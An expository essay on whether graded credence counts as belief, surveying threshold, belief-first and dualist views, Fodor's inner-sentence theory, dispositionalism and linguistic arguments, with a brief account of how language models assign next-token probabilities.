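# Whether graded credence can count as belief, and whether language models have either

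## Belief, credence and content: the terms of the question

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has towards whatever she takes to be true. It requires no reflection, and most beliefs are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. Credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 to 1. In everyday talk, people express both belief and credence. They say simply that they think the shop is open, and they also say that they are fairly sure or nearly certain of it. Frankish (2009), in *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief*, points out that people also explain their own actions by citing sometimes how confident they were and sometimes just what they thought.

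Philosophers still disagree about how belief and credence are related, a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief. The dispute now matters outside philosophy because people say that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, believe things, or are confident or unsure of them. To assess such a claim, we need to know whether the speaker means belief or credence, and whether having one involves having the other.

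### Attitude, strength and content

Suppose Pia is 90 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow. The content of her state is that it will rain tomorrow. Philosophers call this content, which is either true or false, a proposition. An Italian speaker who expects rain tomorrow in the same place has an attitude to the same proposition, whatever words he would use for it.

Other people can take different attitudes to that proposition. Pia's neighbour, who is getting married outdoors, fears that it will rain, and a farmer down the road hopes that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. Such attitudes are called "propositional attitudes", and they include belief, hope, fear, desire and many others. Belief differs from hope and desire in what should change when mind and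 world do not match. If tomorrow is dry, anyone who believed that it would rain was mistaken, but the farmer who hoped for rain is only disappointed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes this as a difference in "direction of fit": a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it.

An attitude's strength is distinct from its content. A new forecast might lower Pia's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, but the content would still be that it will rain tomorrow. Hopes also vary in strength, but the strength of a hope doesn't measure confidence. The farmer may hope desperately for rain that he thinks has a one in twenty chance of coming.

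The word "probably" can blur the distinction between strength and content. "Pia thinks it will probably rain" can report either fairly strong confidence whose content is that it will rain, or a plain belief, of no particular strength, whose content is that rain is probable. Much of the dispute about belief and credence is over which reading describes Pia's mental state.

### Confidence as a number

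On the usual scale, a credence of 0 means certainty that a proposition is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means regarding it as equally likely to be true or false. In *On the Independence of Belief and Credence*, Jackson gives her own credences as about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2 and about 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow. She believes both propositions. The older scheme, in which a person believes a proposition, disbelieves it or withholds belief, cannot represent the difference in her confidence.

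Credences behave like probabilities, or at any rate most philosophers who work with them think that they should. Write c(P) for a person's credence in the proposition P. The basic rules are that c(P) never falls below 0 or rises above 1, that a logical truth gets 1, and that where P and Q cannot both be true, c(P or Q) = c(P) + c(Q). Two consequences matter most here. Since "it will rain or it will not" is a logical truth, and its two halves exclude each other,

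c(P) + c(not-P) = 1.

If Pia's credence in rain is 0.9, her credence in no rain should be 0.1. The other consequence concerns conjunctions, that is, propositions joined by "and". Rain can come with wind or without it, so her credence in rain is the sum of her credences in those two cases, and neither part can exceed the sum:

c(P and Q) ≤ c(P).

She should never be more confident of rain and wind together than she is of rain.

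Pia cannot find the number 0.9 by looking inward, so it has to be measured some other way. Gillies's *The subjective theory* recounts that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, independently arrived at the idea of measuring belief through betting in the late 1920s. Ramsey proposed that the strength of a belief is "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He thought betting was a fair sample of such action, since anyone who walks to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run. He rejected the idea that the strength of a belief is the intensity of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they most take for granted. Someone who cuts a slice of bread is very sure that it will not poison her, but she doesn't feel this certainty as she cuts.

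De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, gave an exact way to measure a person's confidence that an event will happen. She names the price she thinks right for a ticket that pays 100 lire if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If she names 30 lire, her betting ratio for the event is 0.30, and that ratio measures her confidence. She must be ready to buy or sell at that price. Gillies explains that she would name a low price if she knew she would be buying and a high one if she knew she would be selling, so when she doesn't know which, the only safe course is to name the price she really thinks right. De Finetti used to have his students set such ratios for Italian football matches, and the porter, whom he invited to join in, nearly always did best.

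The betting picture also gives an argument for the rules. De Finetti takes a contest that can end in a win, a draw or a loss, and a person who sets the ratios at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30. An opponent can buy all three tickets from her for 90 lire and collect 100 whatever happens. If she sets them at 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent can sell her all three for 110 lire and pay back 100. She avoids a certain loss only if the ratios add up to 1. Pia is exposed to the same certain loss if she has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, and anyone who prices "rain and wind" above "rain" is exposed to a similar one. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they call credences "coherent" if they don't allow one.

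It is doubtful how much this argument proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* observes that a person with incoherent credences can decline to bet, and that an opponent could just as well arrange the bets so that she is certain to win. The rules of probability also require full confidence in every logical truth, including those so complicated that a sensible person would be unsure of them. Gillies accepts betting as a reasonable measure in many cases, but not for universal scientific laws. So it seems better to treat the willingness to bet as evidence of a credence than as the credence itself, and to treat the rules as standards that a person may fail to meet. Moon and Jackson's *Credence* likewise defines a credence as a degree of confidence, and treats whether it obeys the rules as a further question about how rational the person is.

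### Three views of how belief and credence are related

Granted that Pia has a credence of 0.9 in rain, does she believe that it will rain?

On the threshold view, which philosophers often call Lockean and which Richard Foley has defended, believing something is just having a credence in it above a certain level. Moon and Jackson borrow Mark Kaplan's comparison that being a millionaire is just having enough wealth. Whether Pia believes that it will rain therefore depends on the threshold. She does if it is 0.8 but not if it is 0.95, though a forecast giving a slightly higher chance of rain would raise her credence above 0.95. Some philosophers set the threshold at 1, which would leave Pia without the belief and most people with far fewer beliefs than they think they have. Others let it vary with the context or the stakes.

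The belief-first view instead takes belief as the basic attitude and explains a credence as a belief about how likely something is. Pia's credence of 0.9 in rain is her belief that the probability of rain is 0.9. The number is part of the content rather than the attitude, which is plain belief. Vaguer states are beliefs with vaguer contents. A high credence in rain is a belief that rain is likely, and having some credence above zero can be no more than a belief that it might rain.

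This view needs an account of what "likely" means in such beliefs. It cannot mean "I am confident that", because the view would then explain Pia's confidence as a belief about her confidence. David Christensen also objects to reading it as a claim about frequencies, since a person can be 0.4 confident that a student cheated without thinking about how often students of some kind cheat. Moon and Jackson agree with him on both points. They mean "likely" in the ordinary sense in which someone can say, before doing the calculation, that 567 × 123 = 69,741 is unlikely but possible, and afterwards that it is very likely. The product could not have been different, so the likelihood here depends on the speaker's evidence.

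According to dualism, belief and credence are separate attitudes and neither consists in the other. Pia has a credence of 0.9 that it will rain, and whether she believes that it will rain is a further fact about her. Jackson defends dualism and so does not hold the view defended in the joint paper with Moon, though both think critics have dismissed that view too quickly. In one version of dualism, the two attitudes have different roles. Someone who has seen her colleague Rachel's coat in the office simply believes that Rachel is in, and says so to a friend who asks in passing. If the police want a list of everyone in the building on the day of a murder, she relies on her credence instead, and says that she is fairly confident Rachel was in but did not actually see her.

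Dualism posits more than its rivals do, and Kaplan poses a well-known challenge to it. If a person's beliefs and credences support the same actions, her beliefs seem unnecessary, and if they support different actions, she would do better to follow her credences. Dualists reply that outright belief has functions that confidence cannot serve, such as keeping reasoning simple enough for a human mind to finish. They object to the belief-first view by pointing to young children and animals, who seem to act on degrees of confidence but may have no beliefs about probability.

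Evidence that belief and high credence always occur together would not decide between these positions. Jackson notes that a dualist can accept that people believe something exactly when their confidence passes a certain level, and still hold that belief and credence are two states. Evidence that high credence sometimes occurs without belief is more informative, because a person who was confident above the threshold but lacked the belief would be a counterexample to the threshold view.

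### What the question is asking

The question "Can graded credence count as belief?" combines at least three questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another.

One question is whether belief itself has degrees, as heat does. The phrase "degree of belief", which Ramsey and de Finetti used for what is now usually called credence, suggests that it does. Moon and Jackson mostly avoid the phrase because whether beliefs come in degrees is in dispute. None of the three views requires beliefs to come in degrees. A defender of the threshold view can say that confidence comes in degrees but belief does not, just as wealth comes in degrees but being a millionaire does not. A belief-first theorist locates the degrees in the content of Pia's belief.

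Whether credence is a kind of belief is a different question from whether high credence is belief, because it also covers low credences. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain does not believe that it will rain. If her state is a belief at all, it must be a belief in some other proposition, such as that rain is unlikely. This is the belief-first answer, and it makes credence a kind of belief only by changing what is believed. On the threshold view, beliefs are instead a kind of credence, namely the high ones.

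Another question is whether high credence is enough for belief. On the threshold view it is, because belief consists in high credence. A dualist can accept or deny that belief and high credence always occur together. One reason to deny it is that people who are almost certain their lottery ticket will lose do not seem to believe outright that it will. A belief-first theorist can also take either side. As the philosopher Julia Staffel has pointed out, someone can accept both the belief-first view and a threshold if believing that rain is probable enough already involves believing that it will rain.

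### Fodor and language models

All of this assumes that Pia's states have content, in this case that they are about rain. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was a leading philosopher of mind who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, also had a large influence on cognitive science. He held that a belief is a sentence in an inner language of thought that plays a certain role in reasoning and action (philosophers' shorthand for this role is the "belief box"). He also argued against holism, the view that a belief's content depends on everything the believer takes to bear on its truth.

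A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates, for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It does this with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In the first and longest phase of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens that actually came next receive a higher probability. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and calculates again. After the first phase, the network continues any text in the manner of its sources, whether the text is a chemistry lesson or a conspiracy theory. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, ratings by people or other models,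 and tasks such as mathematics problems where a computer can check the result. This changes the same weights, and with them the next-token probabilities, so that useful replies become more likely. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary, as a coherent person's credences would over a set of rival possibilities. But each one measures how likely a token is to come next, not how likely an event such as rain is.

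## The argument from mental architecture: belief as an inner sentence

On Fodor's theory, Pia's belief that it will rain gets its content from an inner sentence, and the sentence's role makes her state a belief rather than a hope or a fear. If minds work like this, her confidence of 0.9 must depend on something about the sentence itself, on how her mind uses it, or on what it means.

### Inner sentences and the belief box

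The idea of a mental language goes back to the Middle Ages, and Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Philosophers often call this language Mentalese. Its words correspond roughly to concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains. Someone has the concept of a whale only if her mind contains a Mentalese word that stands for whales. The words combine into sentences, and what a sentence means depends on its words and their arrangement. These sentences are brain states, and nobody sees or hears them.

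To believe something is to stand in a particular relation to such a sentence. If we write B for the relation, then

X believes that P if and only if X bears the relation B to an inner sentence that means that P.

Desire, hope and fear each have their own relation in place of B, so the same sentence can serve for all of them. A thinker bears B to a sentence if she reasons from it and relies on it in pursuing what she wants. Saying that the sentence is in her belief box means only this, and the theory does not require a separate compartment in the brain. Suppose Mary wants orange juice and believes that there is some in the refrigerator. "I drink orange juice" is in her desire box and "there is orange juice in the refrigerator" is in her belief box, and together they cause her to walk to the refrigerator. If the sentence about the refrigerator were in her desire box instead, she might go to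 the shop.

On this theory, thinking is a series of events in which some inner sentences cause others. A thinker with "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" in her belief box comes to have "Moby Dick is a mammal" there too. Fodor compared this to a computer, which manipulates symbols by their form alone. If its rules are well chosen, such a machine never derives a falsehood from truths, and he thought this explained how a physical object could reason.

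People also seem to believe many things that they have never thought about, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Such a sentence was probably not in anyone's belief box before the question came up. Fodor therefore limited the theory to what he called core cases, in which a belief affects a person's reasoning or action. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", meaning that if a belief has effects, an inner sentence must produce them.

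Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued for inner sentences from two features of thought. Thought is productive, meaning there is no limit to the new thoughts a person could have. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that Mary gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on, limited only by memory and patience. A finite brain could do this by repeatedly applying rules for combining a limited stock of inner words. Thought is also systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the first thought requires inner words for John, Mary and loving, anyone who can think it already has what the second requires. This also explains why the ability to think these thoughts doesn't bring with it the ability to think that whales are mammals, which takes different words.

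A sceptic can reply that the unlimited capacity is an idealisation, since everyone has only finitely many thoughts in a lifetime. The argument from systematicity doesn't depend on that idealisation. But both of these well-known arguments for Fodor's theory support the inner sentences more than they support any account of the belief box. Someone who wonders whether Mary loves John shows the same ability to put the words together as someone who believes that she does. So we learn little from the arguments about what believing adds to having a thought, which we need to know to find a place for credence.

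### Does the theory make belief all or nothing?

Just as a written sentence is either on the page or not, an inner sentence seems to be either in the belief box or not. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats this as a difficulty for the theory. Representations seem to be "either fully present in the mind or wholly absent", whereas belief is continuous, since confidence varies and people can also be partway between believing something and not believing it.

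Fodor does not seem to have argued that belief is all or nothing, though others drew that conclusion from his account. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he wrote that a scientific psychology must meet three conditions to vindicate beliefs and desires (quoted in Jones, Mulaire and Stich, *Staving Off Catastrophe*, 1991). It must posit states with meanings we can assess, for instance as true or false, those states must have causal powers, and the generalisations of common-sense psychology must be largely true of them. These conditions allow for degrees of belief, and common sense includes generalisations about confidence, such as that people will risk more on what they are surer of.

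Fodor was also "mostly silent" on what puts a sentence in the belief box, as Pautz says in *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*. Pautz does find a tentative suggestion, in a 1992 book by Fodor and Ernest Lepore, that beliefs interact with desires "according to some decision theory or other". In standard decision theory, an agent weighs each possible outcome by how probable she takes it to be, so this suggests that Fodor and Lepore expected degrees of confidence to play some role. Rey, in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, even counts it in the theory's favour that sentences are natural objects for probabilistic reasoning and decision theory to work on.

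In *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees*, Moon (2017) argues directly from inner sentences to the conclusion that beliefs have no degrees. The argument is short and appears in brackets, alongside longer arguments from ordinary language and from what it takes for any property to have degrees. If beliefs are concrete representations in the brain, then they are individuals, which are countable things like rocks, trees and dogs. There can be more or fewer dogs in a room, but there are no degrees of dog. Individuals do not come in degrees, so beliefs do not either. Moon offers this argument only to people who already think that beliefs are representations.

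The argument depends on identifying the belief with the inner sentence itself. In the formula above, believing is a relation to the sentence, and a relation can come in degrees even if the things it relates do not. Closeness to a tree comes in degrees, for example, although being a tree does not. Moon also accepts that a thing without degrees, such as a deer, can have a property with degrees, such as mass, so an inner sentence could have a strength. Belief could still come in degrees even if a sentence either plays the role of a belief or does not. As Moon points out, a thing either has mass or lacks it, yet mass is a standard example of something that comes in degrees.

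### Clutter, and a cow at 0.4

Schwitzgebel raises two more specific objections in a footnote. One is that degrees of belief would clutter the mind. The theory already has trouble with the endless beliefs people seem to have, such as that there are fewer than ten planets, fewer than eleven, and so on. If being undecided about something is also a belief, of a low or middling degree, then a person may need an inner sentence for every possible proposition.

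The other objection concerns how a graded belief gets its content. Many defenders of representations hold, roughly, that a belief is about cows because cows normally cause it, and that the belief that a cow is there is the one a cow's presence tends to produce. Schwitzgebel asks how this applies to a belief, held with 0.4 confidence, that a cow is there. A cow in plain view would normally produce much more confidence than that, and a cow can't be two-fifths present.

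Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, answers both objections on Fodor's behalf. Someone who has considered whether there is life on Mars may believe that there is, believe that there isn't, or suspend judgement. All three can be different attitudes to the same inner sentence. Credences are finer distinctions among these attitudes and require no additional sentences.

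For propositions that a person has never considered, Rowbottom appeals to dispositions, meaning tendencies to do something when the occasion arises. Before reading this paragraph, most people had no inner sentence expressing the proposition that half of 888,888,888,888 is 444,444,444,444, but they were disposed to form one and to be very confident of it. Similarly, a person can be disposed to have a certain credence in a proposition without yet having an inner sentence that expresses it.

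Rowbottom treats conditional credences similarly. Pia has a credence in rain on the supposition that the barometer falls, another on the supposition that the wind turns, and so on for any evidence she might get. If each of these required its own inner sentence, the clutter would be far worse than anything Schwitzgebel mentions. But her conditional credence in rain may just be the credence she is disposed to have in rain if she comes to believe, or assumes, that the barometer is falling. She can have that disposition without thinking about barometers. Nor does she need a credence in every combination of things she has thought about. She may have views on whether acupuncture relieves pain and on whether Barack Obama was once president without ever having considered the two together.

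Rowbottom calls the resulting theory "dispositional representationalism". On this theory, an active belief or credence, meaning one that someone is using in their thinking, requires an inner sentence, but a disposition to form such a belief or credence does not.

This seems to me a good answer to the charge of clutter, though it has a cost.

This repeats Fodor's treatment of the elephants on Jupiter, so the problem is no worse for credences than for outright beliefs. But then most of Pia's credences are not relations to inner sentences, and the theory covers only those active in her thinking. Fodor's slogan still requires a separate inner sentence for every credence that affects what she does. Someone crossing an icy car park adjusts her steps to many small risks at once, and it is doubtful that she has a sentence for each. Rowbottom leaves such questions about what the mind stores to empirical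 research.

On the cow, Rowbottom separates how an inner sentence gets its meaning from how someone comes to have a particular credence in it. A sentence can have its meaning without anyone believing it. After a horror film, a person who sees a strange shadow may wonder whether a vampire is there, though no vampire has ever caused anyone to think so. The credence is usually caused by evidence of a certain strength. If someone sees an animal lying in the distance that she knows is a bull or a cow, can't see an udder, and notices a muscular build that slightly favours a bull, she may have a credence of 0.4 that it is a cow. Many other situations could produce the same credence, and nobody could list them all. But outright beliefs have no simple standard cause either. When a person comes to believe Pythagoras's theorem on a particular day, her evidence explains why, and the theorem's truth hardly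 does, since it could not have been false.

Fodor's own theory of meaning strengthens this reply. As Pautz describes it, causal connections with the world fix the meanings of inner words, and grammar fixes the meanings of sentences. The inner word for cows therefore means the same whether the thinker is certain that a cow is there, doubts it or only imagines it. Schwitzgebel's question is harder to answer for someone who explains the content of each whole belief by its normal cause.

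Rowbottom explains less about what makes the credence 0.4 rather than 0.5. People are often more confident than their evidence warrants, so the strength of the evidence can't be the whole explanation. The value must depend partly on what the credence leads a person to do. Rowbottom suggests that someone with a credence of 0.4 might take a small bet at suitable odds, or look elsewhere if she urgently needs a cow. Such actions also depend on what else she wants and thinks.

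### Where the degrees could go

Rowbottom mentions the possibility of a two-part representation ⟨P, n⟩, where P is the inner sentence and n is its strength. Suppose Pia has "it will rain" with a strength of 0.9. The number is not part of what she thinks, so she needs no concept of probability. Some later followers of Fodor also give beliefs a strength. Pautz quotes Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum as holding that beliefs "will increase in strength over time", but strength here might mean how hard a belief is to dislodge, which is not obviously the same as confidence.

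If the strength is a credence, it can be low, so having the sentence with some strength or other is not enough for belief. The obvious remedy is to adopt the threshold view.

Attached strengths also make reasoning harder to explain. Fodor's mind can go from "it will rain and it will be windy" to "it will rain" by an operation that detaches one part of the sentence, whatever the sentence is about. Now suppose that Pia has "it will rain" and "it will be windy" at 0.9 each. Her credence in both together should be

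c(rain and wind) = c(rain) × c(wind, supposing rain).

If she is certain that it will be windy if it rains, the answer is 0.9. If she thinks that any dry day would be windy and any calm day would be wet, the answer is 0.8, because she gives a chance of 0.1 to a dry, windy day and another 0.1 to a wet, calm one. The strengths are the same in both cases, so no operation on them alone could give the right result. Rowbottom can appeal to Pia's disposition to be more or less confident of wind when she supposes that it will rain. But then the answer depends on something beyond the inner sentences and their strengths.

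Another proposal, a form of dualism, is that credence is a separate attitude to the same sentence. Rowbottom tentatively prefers this version for human beings, and argues that it doesn't require the mind to store every sentence twice, once for belief and once for credence. A person can believe that it will rain and fear that it will by having two attitudes to one sentence, and Rowbottom considers the talk of boxes misleading if it suggests otherwise. The mind still has to represent the degree somehow, so this proposal needs something like a strength for the credence, and it faces the same difficulty about rain and wind.

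Rowbottom argues that belief and credence are separate attitudes because they seem to do different things. People use their beliefs as premises and are slow to reconsider them. They use credences to set odds and to prepare for events they don't expect. Someone might bet a dollar at a million to one that a human will walk on Mars within fifteen years without believing it will happen. Beliefs may also arise without credences. A fencer who sees a blade coming parries at once, and may believe it is coming from the left without having formed any degree of confidence about it. Rowbottom acknowledges that this example is only a conjecture, since people can have credences they are not aware of.

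An experiment with rats gives the idea a little more support. The psychologist J. David Smith and a colleague trained rats to distinguish a single repeated pitch from two alternating pitches, rewarding correct answers and letting the rats skip to a new trial. The rats did not skip more often when the two pitches were closer together and the task was harder, although monkeys and dolphins do in similar experiments. Smith thinks that rats are not aware of being uncertain. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that they have degrees of belief but lack a mechanism that makes an animal hold back when two plans are almost equally attractive. Rowbottom suggests that rats may have outright beliefs and no credences, and just make more mistakes as the sounds become more alike. Since all three explanations fit the result, it shows only that belief without credence is a possibility worth testing.

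If people have both outright beliefs and credences, something must keep the two consistent, or Pia could believe outright that it will rain while having a credence of 0.2 that it will. Rowbottom thinks minds need such coordination anyway, since people don't normally strongly fear and strongly desire the same thing. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has suggested a simpler arrangement, in which a person never has an active belief and an active credence about the same proposition at the same time.

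The belief-first view instead puts the sentence "the probability of rain is 0.9" in Pia's belief box, which can still be entirely all-or-nothing. This changes Fodor's theory least, because it adds only an inner word for probability. It also makes her reasoning about rain and wind easier to describe, since the box can hold further sentences about how likely wind is if it rains.

Rowbottom, like other dualists, rejects this proposal because of how young children behave. A boy may walk but refuse to run across a glass-bottomed bridge, though he will run across a wooden one without hesitating. If he has no inner word for probability, no inner sentence about probability can explain the difference. Even babies do well at some tasks that involve uncertainty, but Rowbottom argues that a brain can compute probabilities without having a concept of them.

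The bridge is not an ideal example, because a boy who can see the drop beneath his feet may be frightened even if he has no doubt that the glass will hold. The difference is then in his fear, not his confidence. A belief-first theorist can also say that the boy needs only a rough notion, such as that the glass might break. Rowbottom answers that possibility and probability are different, since a point picked at random from a circle could be any point, yet each has a probability of zero. That difference seems to matter more for a mathematician's concept than for whatever a child might need. Fodor also held that a great many concepts are innate, so a follower could suppose that the boy had an inner word for "likely" before he learned the English one. But this defence lacks independent evidence for the inner word. If the only reason to think that the boy has it is that he behaves cautiously,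 a strength attached to "the bridge will hold" explains his behaviour just as well.

### Belief as a pattern of tendencies

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, most philosophers of mind today accept the main parts of the representational picture. Schwitzgebel defines belief without that picture, in an account of the kind philosophers call dispositionalism. On his view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to have enough of the tendencies that people associate with that belief, such as saying so, going there to get one, feeling surprised if the shelf is empty, and concluding that there is beer in the house. No single tendency is necessary. Joe may tell a guest that he has no beer and still believe that he has some, because his wish to keep it explains the lie.

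On this account, low confidence is one way a person can have only part of the pattern. If Joe becomes less sure about the beer, he will hesitate before saying there is some, he will be less surprised to find none, and he may tell his guest that he will check. Schwitzgebel thinks that saying someone with a credence of 0.75 believes something can be right in one conversation and misleading in another. He rejects the suggestion that any credence above 0.5 is a belief. He finds it as artificial to call a credence of 0.55 a genuine belief as to say that a colour is really yellow when it is 55 per cent yellow, 25 per cent blue and 20 per cent red.

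A person can also partly have a belief without having middling confidence in it. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun for a man. In another of his examples, Geraldine sincerely denies to her friends that her son smokes marijuana, but is frightened and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. It would be wrong to give either woman a credence of 0.6, because each is quite confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others. Schwitzgebel says that once we have described all their tendencies, there is no further fact about what they really believe. If he is right, a number from 0 to 1 cannot measure the degree to which someone has a belief, even if it measures her confidence well.

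A follower of Fodor can instead say that Ellen has an inner sentence for the general rule and others for the exceptions, and that what she says depends on which comes to mind. This explains her inconsistency without appealing to a state halfway between believing and not believing. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's account has no real advantage over representational theories in such cases. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, still counts these cases against representational theories, along with beliefs that change gradually, and calls the difficulty "the Problem of Indiscrete Belief". Geraldine is harder to describe in terms of stored sentences, because she doesn't merely forget what she has seen. But a representationalist could say that she has contradictory sentences in her belief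 box, and that her mood affects which one she uses.

Critics also doubt that a pattern of tendencies can explain anything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum compare Schwitzgebel with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, because both treat learning as acquiring tendencies to respond rather than a mental structure that would explain those tendencies. Schwitzgebel accepts that some brain state causes Joe to go to the fridge, and is even willing to call that state the belief, as long as it never occurs without the tendencies.

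Pautz supports Schwitzgebel's side with a case in which a person's inner state changes while her tendencies stay the same. An early human with no spoken language tastes vanilla ice cream for the first time and devours it for five minutes. For ten seconds a fault in her brain replaces the inner sentence "this tastes sweet and good" with "this tastes horribly bitter", and replaces her desire for something sweet with a desire for something bitter. The two errors cancel out, so she enjoys the taste and goes on eating exactly as before. If the new sentences are in her belief and desire boxes, she believes for ten seconds that the ice cream is disgusting, though nothing in her experience or behaviour has changed. If they are not in the boxes, she has no belief about its taste for those ten seconds. Pautz finds both results absurd and concludes that belief must depend on what a person experiences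 and is disposed to do. Fodor would probably have accepted the first result, since he was willing to say that people can believe "things that are arbitrarily mad".

Similarly, suppose that a fault lowered the strength of Pia's inner sentence "it will rain" from 0.9 to 0.4, but a second fault made up for the change, so that she would still make the same bets, pack the same umbrella and be just as surprised by a dry day. A defender of inner strengths could say that she had become less confident without any sign of it, but this is hard to believe, since nothing would then connect the number with her confidence. The defender could instead say that a strength counts as 0.9 because of what it makes her do and feel. Her tendencies would then determine how confident she is, and the inner sentence would at most explain why she has them.

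## Evidence from ordinary language and from experiments on people

Even if Pia's tendencies determine how confident she is, her confidence may not be what people mean when they say she believes it will rain. One way to find out is to look at how people use the word "believe". Another is to study how people handle information they are unsure of, since a mind that has credences and also settles some questions outright might handle it differently from a mind that has only credences.

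### "Much confidence" and "much belief"

Many philosophers argue that belief comes in degrees because people are more confident of some things than of others. Moon objects that this assumes belief and confidence are the same thing. The two words behave differently in English. "I have much confidence that she is the one" makes sense, but "I have much belief that she is the one" doesn't.

Because one odd-sounding phrase proves little, Moon offers a more general argument that belief does not come in degrees. Count nouns, such as "tree", have plurals and go with "many", while mass nouns, such as "energy", go with "much". Hope, fear, desire, doubt and confidence all come in degrees, and English has a mass noun for how much of each a person has, as in "little hope" or "much fear". English speakers can't use "belief" this way. They can say that there is more religious belief in this century than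 in the last, but that compares how many beliefs two populations have, not how much anyone believes one proposition.

The philosopher Scott Sturgeon finds nothing wrong with "John believes that P more than Jane does" or "John believes that P but not fully", and treats them as evidence that belief is graded. Four years earlier, P. M. S. Hacker had used almost the same example to argue that belief is not graded, writing that "I cannot believe that p more than you do". Moon agrees with Hacker but admits that the argument won't persuade anyone who agrees with Sturgeon. English may also just lack a phrase for degrees of belief. As Moon points out, nobody says that Fred has "more height" than Sally, although height comes in degrees.

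Everyone accepts that a person can believe something firmly, but Moon treats firmness as a property of a belief, not an amount of it. On this account, someone who believes something firmly is hard to talk out of it. Similarly, a zoo visitor can see a panda more or less clearly, but she either sees it or she doesn't. "She is very pregnant" describes how far along someone is, without implying that pregnancy has degrees.

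Firmness is also different from confidence, as Moon shows with the example of Fred. Fred reads in a religious text, which he takes to be infallible, that it will rain on 1 January 3000. He is only moderately confident of this, because he knows he may have misread the text. Then he has a vision of an angel, who tells him that all future evidence on the matter will be misleading, so from then on he ignores whatever people tell him for or against the prediction. In old age he has forgotten the vision, but by now his moderate confidence is a habit that almost nothing could change. Conversely, someone can be nearly certain that a meeting is on Tuesday and change her mind after one look at the calendar.

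So when people say that one belief is stronger than another, they may be comparing how confident the believers are or how hard it would be to change their minds. The example leaves open whether either of these is a degree of belief, and Moon needs a further argument to show that neither is.

### Weak and strong words for belief

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that the everyday notion of belief demands much less than assertion does. They therefore reject an assumption philosophers often make, that whoever has enough evidence to believe something also has enough to assert it. For example, a racegoer might say "I think horse number five will win the race" while giving the horse one chance in three, provided that no other horse has a better chance. If that is belief, it doesn't require great confidence.

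Those who think that belief doesn't require certainty rely on two tests. The first is that people usually take "Pia doesn't believe that it will rain" to mean that she believes it won't. Stronger words don't work this way, since "Pia isn't certain that it will rain" doesn't suggest that she is certain it won't. The second is that it sounds natural to say "I believe it will rain, but I'm not sure". Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that other everyday expressions for belief fail both tests. "Convinced" seems to be one of them. A person who isn't convinced that it will rain need not be convinced that it won't, and "I'm convinced that it will rain, but I'm not sure" sounds wrong.

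English therefore seems to have words for weaker and stronger states of belief, with "believe" among the weaker ones. This is a problem for anyone who uses the verb "believe" to study outright belief, whatever their view of credence.

The word "probably" can express limited confidence or belong to the content of a belief. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, finds evidence of both uses in English grammar. In "Probably she is in Spain", the word makes the speaker's claim more tentative, much as "perhaps" would. "It is probable that she is in Spain" is a definite claim about a probability. One sign of the difference is that "It is not probable that she is in Spain" is natural English, whereas "It is not the case that probably she is in Spain" is awkward. "She is probably in Spain" can be read either way. On the belief-first view, both uses express the same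 state of mind. The grammatical difference can't refute this view, since a language may have two ways of expressing one state.

### Millionaires and thirsty travellers

Moon's most ambitious argument is about what it takes for something to come in degrees. A 25-gram snow globe and a 5-gram marble both have mass, but the globe has more. Philosophers call mass a "determinable" and the specific masses its "determinates". Anything that has a determinate also has the determinable, so anything that weighs 25 grams has mass. Moon argues that a property comes in degrees only if its determinates run from less to more. Being coloured doesn't meet this condition, because a red thing doesn't have more colour than an orange one.

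If belief comes in degrees, it must have determinates of this kind. They can't be all the levels of confidence, because someone with only slight confidence that it will rain does not believe that it will. On the threshold view, they could be the levels above the threshold. Moon responds with Kaplan's example of being a millionaire, which covers only the part of the wealth scale from a million dollars up. A person with $1,000,010 is not more of a millionaire than a person with $1,000,005. Moon proposes that, in general, a property that covers only part of another property's scale does not come in degrees, so if belief is high confidence, it doesn't either. Moon finds no other plausible candidates for the determinates and concludes that belief has no degrees.

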